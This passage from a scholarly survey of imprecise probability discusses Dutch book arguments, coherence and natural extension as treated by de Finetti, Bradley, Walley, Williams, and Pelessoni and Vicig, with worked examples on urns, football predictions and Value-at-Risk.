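De Finetti also gave a version of the argument without an opponent. The agent announces a number $\mu$ for each event and receives a penalty of $(1-\mu)^2$ if the event occurs and $\mu^2$ if it does not. If its numbers break the laws of probability, some other set of numbers has a lower total penalty in every state. For example, suppose $A$ and $B$ can't both occur. Announcing 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5 for $A$, $B$ and "$A$ or $B$" then gives a total penalty about 0.0033 higher in every state than announcing 0.267, 0.267 and 0.533. The agent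 doesn't have to trade, but it still has to announce a single number for each event.

A defender of precise prices can also explain why real bookmakers don't have them. Bookmakers want a profit, so their margins are weak evidence of their opinions. Bradley's doctoral thesis compares the agent in a Dutch book argument to a cooperative insurer, which sets its premiums just high enough to cover the losses it expects. Such an agent's prices reflect its opinions.

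Precise prices are also convenient because they let an agent rank any two options by expected value. Leonard Savage, who derived exact probabilities from axioms about preference, considered allowing incomplete preferences but decided that this meant "losing much in power and advancing little, if at all, in realism". Adam Elga has given a different argument for precision, which is that an agent without it may pass up a certain gain.

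According to Vicig and Seidenfeld (2011) in *Bruno de Finetti and Imprecision*, de Finetti said little about imprecise probability, most of it critical, and knew the theory only in a limited form. Zappia argues in *De Finetti and Savage on the normative relevance of imprecise reasoning* that both men nevertheless allowed an interval of initial probabilities some normative relevance in certain cases.

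### Halpern's four conditions

De Finetti's scheme builds in the duty to trade from the start. Bradley uses a version of the argument, taken from Halpern, that makes this duty a separate assumption. The complement of a bet on $X$ at price $x$ is a bet against $X$ at $1-x$, which amounts to selling the first bet. The agent has preferences among sets of bets, and they satisfy four conditions:

1. Dominance: the agent likes one set of bets at least as much as another if it does at least as well in every state, and prefers it if it does better in every state.
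2. Transitivity: if the agent likes a first set at least as much as a second, and the second at least as much as a third, it likes the first at least as much as the third.
3. Complementarity: for every event and every price, the agent likes the bet at least as much as its complement, or the complement at least as much as the bet.
4. Package: if the agent likes each bet on one list at least as much as the matching bet on another list, it likes the whole of the first list at least as much as the whole of the second.

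Complementarity is weaker than Savage's requirement that an agent rank all available acts. Under Complementarity, an agent may have no preference between a bet on a yellow ball and a bet on rain tomorrow, but it must be willing to take one side or the other of each bet. Package is a form of the combination principle, which has its own critics.

Let $\underline{P}(X)$ be the highest price at which the agent likes buying a bet on $X$ at least as much as selling it, and $\overline{P}(X)$ the lowest price at which it likes selling at least as much as buying. Bradley's thesis proves as much as possible about these prices before using Complementarity.

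Given Dominance and Transitivity, a bet on an impossible event has a price of 0, and a bet on a certain event has a price of 1. Also, if $X$ cannot occur without $Y$, the agent will pay at least as much for a bet on $Y$ as for a bet on $X$.

Adding Package rules out a buying price above the selling price. Suppose the agent buys a bet on $X$ at $\underline{P}(X)$ and a bet against $X$ at $1-\overline{P}(X)$. It likes each bet at least as much as its complement, so by Package it likes the pair at least as much as the complementary pair. The pair always pays 1, so its net result is $\overline{P}(X)-\underline{P}(X)$ in every state. If that were negative, the complementary pair would make a certain profit and Dominance would require the agent to prefer it, contradicting the preference derived from Package.

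Package also connects the price of a combined bet to the prices of its parts. Let $X$ and $Y$ be events that cannot both occur. By Package, the agent likes buying the two separate bets, at its buying prices for each, at least as much as selling them. A single bet on "$X$ or $Y$" for the same total cost gives the same result in every state. By Dominance and Transitivity, the agent therefore likes buying that bet at least as much as selling it, so

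$$\underline{P}(X\text{ or }Y)\ \ge\ \underline{P}(X)+\underline{P}(Y).$$

Prices with this property are called superadditive. The inequality runs the other way for selling prices.

Only the last step needs complementarity. If $\underline{P}(X)$ were lower than $\overline{P}(X)$, then at any price between them the agent would neither prefer one side of the bet nor be indifferent between the two. Complementarity rules this out, so the two prices are equal. The price of "$X$ or $Y$" must then be both at least and at most the sum of the separate prices, so the agent's prices are probabilities.

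### Why Bradley rejects Complementarity

Complementarity is the assumption that ruined the extreme bettor at Bradley's urn, who will pay nothing for a bet on yellow or on blue. It makes her bet against all three colours, with these net results:

| Bet | Red drawn | Blue drawn | Yellow drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against red for 0.60 | −0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Against blue for 0.90 | 0.1 | −0.9 | 0.1 |
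| Against yellow for 0.90 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.9 |
| Total | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Without Complementarity, she would still take the bet against red, which has an expected gain of 0.10. The expected gain on the bet against yellow ranges from −0.60, if there are 70 yellow balls, to 0.10, if there are none. Bradley objects that Complementarity is reasonable only when an agent refuses a bet because of the balance of the evidence, whereas she refuses because the evidence lacks weight.

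Walley calls the requirement of a single price the "dogma of precision" and finds none of the Bayesian arguments for it compelling. One of his examples concerns three rough judgements about the result of a football match. A popular method for turning them into exact probabilities is to choose the distribution with the greatest entropy, which gives a win, a draw and a loss a probability of 1/3 each. The method would give the same answer with no judgements at all, so it loses the information in them.

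Halpern has a similar worry about a coin of unknown bias. An agent who gives heads a probability of 1/2 on each toss and treats the tosses as independent must be more than 99.9% sure that a million tosses will give between 498,000 and 502,000 heads, which is far too confident for someone who knows nothing about the coin. A precise Bayesian can reply that the agent should not treat the tosses as independent. If all biases are equally probable, heads still has a probability of 1/2 on each toss, but the probability of a total in that range is only about 0.004. However, this reply requires exact probabilities for the possible biases, and Bradley objects that nothing in such a case justifies treating them as equally probable.

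### What forced choices reveal

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter about forced choices. They began with an agent that must post prices and let an opponent choose the stakes and the side of each bet. They argued that it would be irrational for such an agent to post prices that violate the laws of probability, and that the same is true of agents in general. The encyclopedia accepts the first step if the opponent wants to profit and is certain to play well, but gives a reason to doubt the second. An agent might have to post a price on a sentence that it knows to be either a logical truth or a logical falsehood, without knowing which. Any price between 0 and 1 guarantees a profit to an opponent who knows the answer, whereas a price of 0 or 1 might turn out to be right. The agent may therefore do best to post an extreme price, although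 its evidence supports only moderate confidence.

Bradley makes the same point with a simpler case. Suppose a bettor could post only 0 or 1 for each event. To avoid a sure loss at the urn, she would have to price one colour at 1 and the other two at 0. Nobody would conclude that she was certain of the colour. If a restriction on her choices can make her prices misrepresent her opinion, a single price she is forced to post is weak evidence that she has a single probability.

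An imprecise agent also doesn't have to lose money when it is forced to choose. It can pick one distribution from its credal set and use it to set all its switching prices. At the urn, the bettor might switch at 0.30 for red and 0.35 for each of the other colours, which add up to 1. She could instead keep 0.30 for red and switch at 0.20 for yellow and 0.50 for blue. Walley allows for this, since he holds that either choice may be reasonable at a price between the buying and selling prices. The forced bettor has to coordinate her choices, but the evidence doesn't determine which distribution she should use. Once she may decline bets again, she has no reason to keep to the one she picked.

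### What remains without Complementarity

Superadditivity alone is a weak requirement. If exactly one of three outcomes will occur, an agent could price a bet on each outcome at 0 and a bet on each pair of outcomes at 0.7. These prices are superadditive, yet buying all three bets on pairs costs 2.10 and pays exactly 2. Dominance and Package together rule this out, so an agent who satisfies the three remaining conditions avoids sure loss.

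The three conditions do not quite guarantee coherence, although Bradley describes the resulting prices as a lower envelope. Suppose there are four outcomes, and the agent will pay 0.5 for a bet on any pair of the first three. Buying all three of these bets costs 1.50 and pays the same as two bets on "one of the first three". Coherence therefore requires the agent to pay at least 0.75 for one such bet. The three conditions require the agent to be willing to buy two of them at 0.75 each. But Package only requires an agent who would buy bets singly to buy them together, not the reverse, so the price of a single bet can stay at 0.5. The scaling axiom for desirable gambles would rule this out.

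Bradley also makes the stronger claim that without Complementarity the prices form a belief function, the central object of Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer's theory of evidence. A belief function comes from dividing a total mass of 1 among events, with no negative amounts. The belief in an event is the sum of the masses on that event and on every event that implies it. The urn prices fit this pattern, with a mass of 0.3 on "red" and 0.7 on "yellow or blue".

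Walley shows that every belief function is a coherent lower probability, but the converse is false, as an example from Halpern demonstrates. Its credal set can be built from two distributions over four states $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$. One gives each state a probability of 1/4, and the other gives $a$ and $c$ a probability of 1/2 each. Suppose an agent likes one set of bets at least as much as another exactly when both distributions give it at least as high an expected gain. These preferences satisfy Dominance, Transitivity and Package. The agent's buying prices are the lower of the two probabilities for each event:

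| Event | Buying price | Mass needed |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| $b$ | 0 | 0 |
| $c$ | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| $a$ or $b$ | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| $b$ or $c$ | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| $a$ or $c$ | 1/2 | 0 |
| $a$, $b$ or $c$ | 3/4 | −1/4 |

The masses in the first six rows add up to 1, but the price of the last event is 3/4, so its own mass must be negative. Bradley's construction assigns masses this way without ensuring that they are nonnegative, so the claim fails.

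Bradley's thesis adds a condition called Distribution Invariance to prove it. If the agent likes a set of bets at least as much as its complement, the total cost of the set must not exceed the sum of the agent's buying prices for the bets in it. This condition is too strong for the purpose. In the urn example, bets on red, yellow and blue that cost 1 in total always return 1, so the set and its complement both have a net payoff of zero. By Dominance, the bettor likes the set at least as much as its complement, so the condition requires her three buying prices to add up to at least 1, but they add up to 0.3. Since Dominance and Package already prevent such a total from exceeding 1, the new condition makes buying prices add up to exactly 1 over every exhaustive list of mutually exclusive events. Applied to an event and its negation, it makes the event's buying and selling prices equal, which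 Bradley wanted to avoid.

### Avoiding loss and having to trade

De Finetti's equation $r=p+q$ therefore combines requirements with different sources. An agent that has promised only to buy can avoid a sure loss without relating $r$ to the other two prices. If it must also treat the combined bet and the two separate bets alike, because their payoffs are the same, then $r$ must be at least $p+q$. The requirement that $r$ be no more than $p+q$ comes from the duty to trade. An opponent can exploit a higher $r$ only by buying the separate bets from the agent for $p$ and $q$, and the bettor at the urn never offered to sell at her buying prices.

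## The case for full coherence in Walley and Williams

An agent that has promised only to buy risks nothing by pricing "$A$ or $B$" below the total of its prices for $A$ and $B$. Walley still regards such prices as inconsistent, because the agent's other commitments already oblige it to pay more. In his 1996 paper on expert systems, he called avoiding sure loss "a much weaker requirement than coherence".

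### What an agent's commitments imply

Miranda illustrates the argument with Jack, a finalist in a television contest, who will draw a ball from an urn of green, red and black balls. The colour determines two prizes. The first is worth 10,000 euros for green, 5,000 for red and nothing for black. The second is worth nothing for green, 5,000 for red and 9,000 for black. Jack will pay up to 5,000 for the first prize and up to 4,000 for the second, and he will sell the second only for more than 6,000. His prices avoid sure loss, because the distribution that makes red certain fits all of them. But compare two trades:

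| Trade | Green | Red | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the first prize for 4,500 | 5,500 | 500 | −4,500 |
| Sell the second prize for 5,500 | 5,500 | 500 | −3,500 |

Jack is committed to the purchase but refuses the sale, even though the sale would leave him just as well off as the purchase if the ball is green or red, and 1,000 better off if it is black. The same comparison holds for prices of 4,999 and 5,001. By offering to buy the first prize for anything under 5,000, Jack has in effect agreed to sell the second for anything over 5,000.

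The general argument has the same form. If prices fail the coherence test with $m > 0$, there is some positive $\delta$ for which, in every state,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\,[f_i-(\underline{P}(f_i)-\delta)]\ \le\ m\,[f_0-(\underline{P}(f_0)+\delta)].$$

(If the supremum in the test is $-s$, then $\delta = s/(n+m)$ works.) The left side is a set of purchases the agent is committed to. The right side is the purchase of $m$ copies of $f_0$, each for $\delta$ more than the highest price the agent named, and it is at least as good in every state. So the agent should accept it too, and should pay $\underline{P}(f_0)+\delta$ for a single copy.

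The argument depends on two premises. The first is the combination principle, which Miranda states to cover positive multiples as well as sums. It makes the whole selection acceptable and allows the step from $m$ copies to one. The second is dominance, which requires an agent that accepts a trade to accept any other trade that does at least as well in every state. Jack's case needs only dominance, because it compares only two trades. The case of the agent that priced $a$, $b$ and "$a$ or $b$" at 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5 also needs the combination principle, because two of the agent's purchases together imply a higher price for the third.

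Neither premise involves a loss or an opponent. Jack would be making the same mistake even if nobody ever offered him a trade. He fails to draw consequences, like someone who accepts the premises of an argument but not its conclusion.

The case against sure loss, in Miranda's version, also uses the combination principle, and adds a different premise, that nobody should accept a trade that loses whatever happens. But an agent who rejects the combination principle can still lose money, because an opponent can combine the agent's offers by accepting them all. The argument for coherence depends on the principle. If combining acceptable gambles can make them unacceptable, an agent may have good reason to pay 0.3 for each of two bets and only 0.5 for the pair.

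Coherence can also be described in terms of loss. Pelessoni and Vicig (2009), in *Williams Coherence and Beyond*, read the definition as a betting scheme in which someone can force the agent to use at most one of its buying prices as a selling price. A coherent agent avoids sure loss under this scheme. De Finetti's scheme allows any number of such reversals, and two are enough to give the bettor at the urn a sure loss, even though her prices are coherent. She will pay up to 0.70 for a bet on "yellow or blue" and nothing for a bet on either colour alone. If she bought the first bet for 0.70 and had to sell both single-colour bets for nothing, she would lose 0.70 whichever colour came up.

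This reading is a weaker justification than the argument from implied commitments. The bettor never agreed to sell any gamble at her buying price, and the scheme gives no reason why she should have to reverse one price but not two. The argument from commitments accounts for both the reversal and the limit to one price, because it involves checking one price at a time to see whether the others imply a higher one.

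### Is a stated price a minimum or a maximum?

An agent with incoherent prices has contradicted itself only if it meant those prices as limits. Jack meant his as limits. He said that he would not sell the second prize for less than 6,000, but his other offer implies that he would. He has to give up one of these statements, and logic doesn't determine which. He could lower his selling price to 5,000, or keep it at 6,000 and cut his buying price for the first prize to 3,750, so that buying the first prize no longer commits him to selling the second for less than 6,000.

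Walley's 1996 paper also allows a weaker reading, in which a stated price is only a lower bound on what the agent would pay. Suppose Jack had said that he would certainly sell for more than 6,000 and had not thought about lower offers. His assessment would then be incomplete, and natural extension would complete it by lowering his selling price to 5,000, without requiring him to take back anything he had said.

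The theory of desirable gambles fits this weaker reading well. In Walley's 1999 account, a person begins by listing some gambles they judge desirable. The list need not be coherent, but it must be part of some coherent set. The person can generate its natural extension by adding every gamble that might win and cannot lose, and then taking all positive multiples and sums. The list can omit a gamble that the others imply without contradicting them, because omitting a gamble does not mean refusing it. To state a maximum price, the person would also need to list gambles to turn down.

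An agent's response to an offer can distinguish the two cases. If the runner-up offers Jack 5,500 for the second prize and he accepts, he had just not finished working out his 6,000 figure. If he understands the offer and still refuses, while remaining willing to pay 4,500 for the first prize, he is rejecting a consequence of his own commitments, and natural extension does not describe what he will do. Whether this refusal causes him a loss that should count as exploitation is a separate question.

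### From rough judgements to prices

Expert systems are computer programs that reason from specialists' judgements, which are rarely complete. Walley proposes taking these judgements in whatever form the specialist finds natural, checking them for sure loss, and then computing what they imply. He illustrates this with a football example in which the specialist gives no numbers, only three judgements about the home team: not winning is at least as probable as winning, a win is at least as probable as a draw, and a draw is at least as probable as a loss.

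Each judgement gives one gamble a buying price of at least 0. This commits her to accepting the gamble with any fixed bonus added, however small.

| Gamble | Win | Draw | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not win" against "win" | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Win" against "draw" | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| "Draw" against "loss" | 0 | 1 | −1 |

If each result has probability 1/3, none of these gambles has a negative expectation, so her judgements avoid sure loss. They would not if she were also willing to pay up to 0.4 for a bet on a loss. If she bought that bet for 0.4 and also took a third of a unit of "win" against "draw" and two thirds of a unit of "draw" against "loss", she would lose 1/15 whatever the result. A program that found this combination could show it to her and let her choose which judgement to change.

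With the original three judgements, the program can go on to natural extension. Two thirds of a unit of "win" against "draw" and one third of a unit of "draw" against "loss" together yield 2/3 if the team wins and −1/3 if it doesn't. Buying a bet on a win for 1/3 has exactly the same result, so the expert should be willing to pay any price below 1/3 for that bet. Sometimes the calculation also needs dominance. Half a unit of "win" against "draw" yields 1/2, −1/2 and 0, and selling a bet on a draw for 1/2 yields 1/2, −1/2 and 1/2. The sale is at least as good in every case, so she should sell at any price above 1/2. Walley gives the full set of prices:

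| Bet | Buying price | Selling price |
|---|---|---|
| Win | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Draw | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Loss | 0 | 1/3 |

Suppose the expert had also said that she would pay 0.20 for a bet on a win. If she means at least 0.20, this is true but adds nothing, because her comparisons already commit her to any price below 1/3, but if she means at most 0.20, it contradicts them. A program that treated every incoherent list as an error would make her correct the remark even when she meant it as a harmless minimum.

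The program should also keep her original judgements after working out the six prices. The distribution that gives a win, a draw and a loss probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 fits all six prices, even though it makes a draw more probable than a win. From the prices alone, the buying price for "win" against "draw" would therefore have to be −1/6, whereas her judgements imply a price of 0.

The same procedure works on a larger scale. Walley, Pelessoni and Vicig's *Direct Algorithms for Checking Coherence and Making Inferences from Conditional Probability Assessments* divides the task into a consistency problem and an inference problem, both of which George Boole posed in 1854. In one example, three teams, X, Y and Z, play each other once in a tournament, and an expert gives an exact probability to each of the 27 possible combinations of results. Team X finishes first on points in combinations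 with a total probability of 0.325. It ties for first in combinations with a total probability of 0.205, and goals or a random draw then decide the winner. The probability that X wins the tournament can therefore be anything from 0.325 to 0.53, even though the expert's probabilities are exact.

Walley and colleagues find it natural to let the expert state intervals, since the answer may be an interval anyway. In the example, she gives rough bounds on X's chances in each of the five tied cases, which narrows the range to between about 0.396 and 0.495. Each exact probability counts as two lower probabilities, one for the event and one for its negation, so she has now made 64 assessments. Few people could work out all the consequences of so many assessments without a computer.

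Walley and Williams treat consistency as avoiding loss, and coherence as a stronger kind of consistency. For unconditional bets, the consistency test reduces to avoiding sure loss. Separating the two conditions is sensible if stated prices are minimums, because natural extension can then complete any list of prices that passes the test.

Lists that fail the test need a different repair, because natural extension can only raise prices. Suppose someone prices bets on a win, a draw and a loss at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4, which add up to 1.3. Walley and colleagues suggest reducing all the prices by the smallest equal amount that removes the sure loss, which gives 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Reducing them by the smallest equal proportion instead gives about 0.385, 0.308 and 0.308. The size of the cut measures how inconsistent the original prices were. Neither method identifies the faulty judgement, so asking the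 expert is still better when possible.

De Cooman and Troffaes (2004), in *Coherent lower previsions in systems modelling*, consider natural extension as one way to combine several experts' assessments of different matters. For assessments of the same matter, they also study conjunction and disjunction. Conjunction combines all the experts' commitments, so it can produce a sure loss when they disagree. If one expert would pay 0.6 for a bet on a win and another 0.6 for a bet against it, the two bets together cost 1.2 and pay 1. Disjunction keeps only the commitments all the experts share, which are safe but may be few.

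De Finetti and Savage agreed that intervals can record unfinished judgements, but they expected the finished judgement to be a single number. Vicig and Seidenfeld report that the two compared this to knowing only the longest and shortest sides of a triangle. The triangle has a definite area, but we know only enough to place it between two limits. On this view, the football expert has an exact probability for a win, but nobody has elicited it yet.

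Natural extension doesn't assume that any such number exists. If the expert had to choose exact probabilities one at a time, each choice would restrict the next. Choosing 1/3 for a win would force her to give a draw and a loss 1/3 each, while choosing 1/2 would let her give a draw anything from 1/4 to 1/2. Her lower probabilities of 1/3, 1/4 and 0 don't require such a sequence of choices. She can use all three as buying prices at once, even though they add up to only 7/12 and no single distribution has all three as its probabilities.

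### From Smith to Williams to Walley

In a 1961 paper, Smith separated the two sides of de Finetti's bets, so that an agent could decline both. Vicig and Seidenfeld regard the paper as transitional. De Finetti and Savage discussed it at length the following year and did not think it described a new kind of coherent behaviour.

Williams went much further in 1975, with a theory that covered conditional previsions and a proof of an envelope theorem, which links coherent prices to credal sets. Few people read the paper at the time, since it remained a technical report until a journal published a revised version in 2007. De Finetti did read it, but Williams recalled in a 2006 interview that de Finetti had found it too close to "formal logic" for his liking, which puzzled Williams. The description fits the argument for coherence, which is more about what an agent's judgements imply than what an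 opponent can win.

Pelessoni and Vicig note that Williams's original definition of coherence required the gambles priced under each condition to form a linear space, so someone who had priced two gambles also had to price their sum and all their multiples. Walley's definition for unconditional gambles has no such requirement. This flexibility matters for expert systems because one can test an expert's judgements as they stand.

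Walley's 1991 book made natural extension a central idea and covered how to elicit imprecise probabilities, use them in statistics and model independence. *Conglomerable coherence*, by Miranda and Zaffalon, observes that his theory differs from Williams's most over conglomerability, a condition that connects an agent's overall opinion to its opinions in each of a possibly infinite number of cases. Walley tried to build this condition into his theory, while Williams left it out.

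### Coherent but unreasonable

A coherent agent can still be unreasonable. The bettor at the urn knows that 30 of the 100 balls are red. If she set a precise price of 0.9 for a bet on red and adjusted her other prices to match, she would be coherent, but she would be ignoring what she knows. Coherence covers only what Miranda calls internal rationality, the consistency of a set of judgements, and not external rationality, their fit with the evidence.

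Walley himself argues in his 1991 book that coherence can be considered too weak to characterise rational probabilistic reasoning fully. Miranda lists possible additions, including principles of symmetry and independence, and a principle of direct inference, under which someone who knows the chance of an event should adopt it as their probability. Direct inference would rule out a price of 0.9 for red. Miranda nevertheless regards coherence as necessary for rationality and the least we should demand of a person's assessments. This claim depends on two premises, of which the combination principle is the more disputed.

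Walley considers coherence unlikely to describe people's intuitive reasoning accurately, and suggests that weaker conditions, such as avoiding sure loss, may be more useful for describing it.

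## Weaker conditions and opponents who can offer only some bets

Coherence and avoiding sure loss belong to a larger family of conditions on an agent's prices. Each condition requires that certain combinations of trades never give the agent a sure loss. The more combinations an opponent may use, the stronger the condition. For example, letting the opponent combine any number of purchases and sales gives a much stronger condition than letting the opponent offer only two trades.

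As before, $g_i = f_i - \underline{P}(f_i)$ is the agent's net gain from buying $f_i$ at its lower prevision, and selling $f_i$ at the same price yields $-g_i$. Each condition in the table requires the supremum of the gain to be at least 0 for every combination it covers. In *Weakly Consistent Extensions of Lower Previsions*, Pelessoni and Vicig (2017) obtain the weaker conditions by limiting the stakes or the number of terms in the sum.

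| Condition | Agent's gain | Trades it covers |
|---|---|---|
| De Finetti's coherence | $\sum_i s_i g_i$, with stakes of either sign | Any finite mix of purchases and sales |
| Walley's coherence | $\sum_{i\ge 1} s_i g_i - s_0 g_0$, with all stakes $\ge 0$ | Any purchases, and the sale of at most one gamble |
| Avoiding sure loss | $\sum_i s_i g_i$, with all stakes $\ge 0$ | Purchases only |
| Convexity | $\sum_{i\ge 1} s_i g_i - g_0$, with $s_i \ge 0$ and $\sum_{i\ge 1} s_i = 1$ | Purchases with a total stake of 1, and one sale with a stake of 1 |
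| 2-coherence | $s_1 g_1 - s_0 g_0$, with $s_1 \ge 0$ and $s_0$ of either sign | The purchase of one gamble, and the purchase or sale of another |
| 2-convexity | $g_1 - g_0$ | One purchase and one sale, with equal stakes |

Every coherent lower prevision is convex and 2-coherent, and every lower prevision with either property is 2-convex. An agent that has named only buying prices has not agreed to the sales in these conditions, which serve as comparisons between its prices.

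### Three bets that lose together

Suppose that exactly one of $a$, $b$ and $c$ will occur, and an agent will pay 0.7 for a bet on any two of them.

| Purchase | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "$a$ or $b$" for 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.7 |
| "$b$ or $c$" for 0.7 | −0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| "$a$ or $c$" for 0.7 | 0.3 | −0.7 | 0.3 |
| All three | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

An opponent who sells the agent all three bets is certain to profit by 0.1, but one who can sell it only two cannot guarantee a profit, whatever the stakes, because any two of the bets both pay off in some outcome. For example, if the agent buys $s$ units of "$a$ or $b$" and $t$ units of "$b$ or $c$", it gains $0.3(s+t)$ when $b$ occurs.

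This protects the agent only if the limit applies to everything it buys. If three customers each sell it one bet, none of them has a sure profit, but the agent has still lost 0.1.

A higher limit can leave the same kind of gap. Suppose there are ten outcomes, and the agent will pay 0.95 for a bet on any nine of them. The ten possible bets together cost 9.50 and pay exactly 9, but any nine of them all win if the outcome that the tenth leaves out occurs, so an opponent needs all ten to guarantee a profit. With $n$ states and a finite list of gambles, however, an opponent never needs more than $n$ different gambles. This follows from Helly's theorem on convex sets, which implies that if every $n$ of the agent's prices are compatible with a common probability distribution, then all the prices are compatible with a single distribution.

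The 0.7 prices are 2-coherent, because buying one of the bets and selling another yields a profit if only the first wins. They are also convex. Prices of 2/3 would be coherent, since they are the expected payoffs when the outcomes are equally probable, and adding 1/30 to each price does not affect the convexity test, because the purchases and the sale in that test have the same total stake. A list of prices can therefore be convex and 2-coherent and still produce a sure loss. The earlier prices of 0.3 for $a$, 0.3 for $b$ and 0.5 for "$a$ or $b$" are also convex and 2-coherent, but they avoid sure loss and fail only Walley's test.

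### Why study conditions this weak?

Pelessoni and Vicig (2016), in *2-coherent and 2-convex Conditional Lower Previsions*, study these conditions to find out how many existing models of uncertainty fit into a betting framework and which consequences of coherence hold under much looser requirements. They do not recommend the conditions as general replacements for coherence.

If an agent has priced every gamble, 2-convexity amounts to a single rule for unconditional prices:

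$$\underline{P}(f)-\underline{P}(g)\ \le\ \sup(f-g).$$

The price of $f$ can exceed the price of $g$ by no more than the most by which $f$ can outpay $g$. It follows that the agent pays at least as much for "$a$ or $b$" as for $a$, which avoiding sure loss does not require. To this rule 2-coherence adds that doubling a gamble doubles its price, and likewise for other positive multiples, and that no buying price exceeds the selling price. Convexity instead adds a rule about mixtures, for $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

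$$\underline{P}(\lambda f+(1-\lambda)g)\ \ge\ \lambda\underline{P}(f)+(1-\lambda)\underline{P}(g).$$

For an agent that has priced every gamble, convexity and 2-coherence together are equivalent to coherence. Suppose the agent pays 0.3 for $a$ and 0.3 for $b$. By convexity, it must pay at least 0.3 for half a unit of "$a$ or $b$", which is an equal mixture of the two bets. By 2-coherence, it must pay twice as much for a whole unit, which is at least 0.6. A price of 0.5 for the whole unit can satisfy either condition alone, but not both.

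Liquidity risk is a practical reason to give up the scaling rule. Someone who can sell one share at the market price may be unable to sell a million at that price, because there are too few buyers. An agent worried about this may sensibly pay less than a million times as much for a million copies of a gamble. Convexity allows this, but coherence and 2-coherence do not.

Convexity alone is unsatisfactory, though, because adding 0.1 to all of an agent's prices leaves them convex, so a convex agent may pay 0.1 for a gamble that always pays nothing. Pelessoni and Vicig therefore also study centered convexity, which requires a price of 0 for this zero gamble. Centered convex prices avoid sure loss. If the gamble sold in the convexity test is the zero gamble, the sale contributes nothing, and the test becomes the ordinary test for sure loss with a total stake of 1. Rescaling the stakes covers every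 other total.

If an agent's prices for finitely many gambles incur a sure loss, Walley and colleagues suggest cutting every price by the same amount, the smallest that removes the loss. This amount is the price that a convex version of natural extension gives the zero gamble. Buying a third of each 0.7 bet loses 1/30 in every state, so the cut in that example is 1/30.

Weaker conditions also support weaker inferences. Suppose an agent has given a 2-convex lower probability to every event, and we extend these prices to other gambles using only 2-convexity. Pelessoni and Vicig (2017) show that the extension never prices a gamble more than 1 above its lowest payoff. A gamble that pays 1,000 if an event occurs and nothing otherwise therefore gets a price of at most 1, even if the event's lower probability is 0.99. Natural extension would price it at 990 or more.

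### Value-at-Risk

One widely used model that fails the stronger conditions comes from finance. Value-at-Risk measures the riskiness of a financial position $X$ by

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(X)=-\inf\{x: P(X\le x)>\alpha\}.$$

The value-at-risk $\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(X)$ is an amount that the loss on a position $X$ exceeds with probability at most $\alpha$. Pelessoni and Vicig (2001), in *Coherent Risk Measures and Upper Previsions*, interpret a risk measure as the least an agent would ask to be paid for taking on the position. If we ignore interest, $-\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(X)$ is then the agent's lower prevision for $X$.

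An agent using Value-at-Risk may incur a sure loss. Suppose there are 25 equally probable states and 25 positions, each of which loses 1 in a different state and nothing in the others. At a level of 5%, every position has a Value-at-Risk of 0, because it loses money with probability 4%. The agent should therefore accept each position for any positive fee. If it accepts all of them for 0.01 each, it collects 0.25 and loses 1 in whichever state occurs, a net loss of 0.75.

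With positions of this kind, a sure loss arises exactly when $\alpha$ is at least the probability of the most probable state. If there are $m$ states, any $\alpha$ below $1/m$ avoids sure loss. Lowering $\alpha$ also makes the assessment more cautious, so caution does not conflict with avoiding sure loss.

A sure loss of this kind can occur even when the opponent isn't hostile. Pelessoni and Vicig observe that a regulator and an insurance company usually cooperate to prevent one, because a regulator that is jointly liable for the company's debts loses money when the company becomes insolvent.

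Value-at-Risk always satisfies centered 2-convexity but not always 2-coherence. Suppose a position gains 2 or loses 1 with equal probability, and $\alpha$ is 60%, far above the usual 1% or 5%. The agent's lower prevision is 2 for the position and 1 for its opposite. The two payoffs cancel, so an agent that buys both at these prices loses 3.

At ordinary levels, Value-at-Risk can also avoid sure loss and still be incoherent. Suppose one position loses 2 in a state with probability 2%, and another loses 1 in a different state with probability 4%. At a level of 5%, each has a Value-at-Risk of 0, but the two together have a Value-at-Risk of 1. Natural extension would correct this by reducing the figure for the pair to 0. If a regulator doesn't allow any figure below the Value-at-Risk, the figures for the separate positions have to rise until they add up to at least 1. Coherence doesn't determine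 how to divide this amount between the position with the larger possible loss and the one more likely to lose.

### Trades that can lose but cannot win

All the conditions in the table allow a combination whose supremum is exactly 0. *Weak Dutch Books with Imprecise Previsions* (Corsato, Pelessoni and Vicig, 2017) calls this a weak Dutch book. The agent cannot win and may lose, although it has no sure loss. For example, an agent that pays 0.5 for a bet on $a$ and 0.5 for a bet on $b$ breaks even if either occurs, and loses 1 if $c$ occurs.

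The only distribution that fits these prices gives $a$ and $b$ a probability of 0.5 each and $c$ a probability of 0. The agent's opinion about $a$ and $b$ is therefore precise, even if its opinions about other matters are imprecise. Corsato and colleagues prove that whenever an agent with coherent unconditional prices faces a weak Dutch book, its prices for the gambles involved are the expectations of a single distribution.

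When the combination contains only purchases, the agent can dismiss the possible loss, because every distribution in its credal set gives the combination an expected gain of at least 0. Since the gain is never positive, each of these distributions must give probability 0 to a loss of ε or more, for any ε > 0.

Combinations that include a sale are less reassuring. The bettor at the urn has a buying price of 0 for a bet on yellow. If she sold that bet for 0, she could not gain anything and would lose 1 if the ball were yellow. Her lower probability for this loss is 0, but her upper probability is 0.7. Corsato and colleagues show that coherence always allows a lower probability of 0 for the loss in a weak Dutch book, and that the upper probability can be as high as 1.

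Under centered convexity, even the lower probability of the loss can be positive. For example, an agent may price $a$, $b$ and "$a$ or $b$" at 0.5 each. Buying the bet on $a$ and selling the bet on "$a$ or $b$" then loses 1 if $b$ occurs and breaks even otherwise, yet the agent gives $b$ a lower probability of 0.5.

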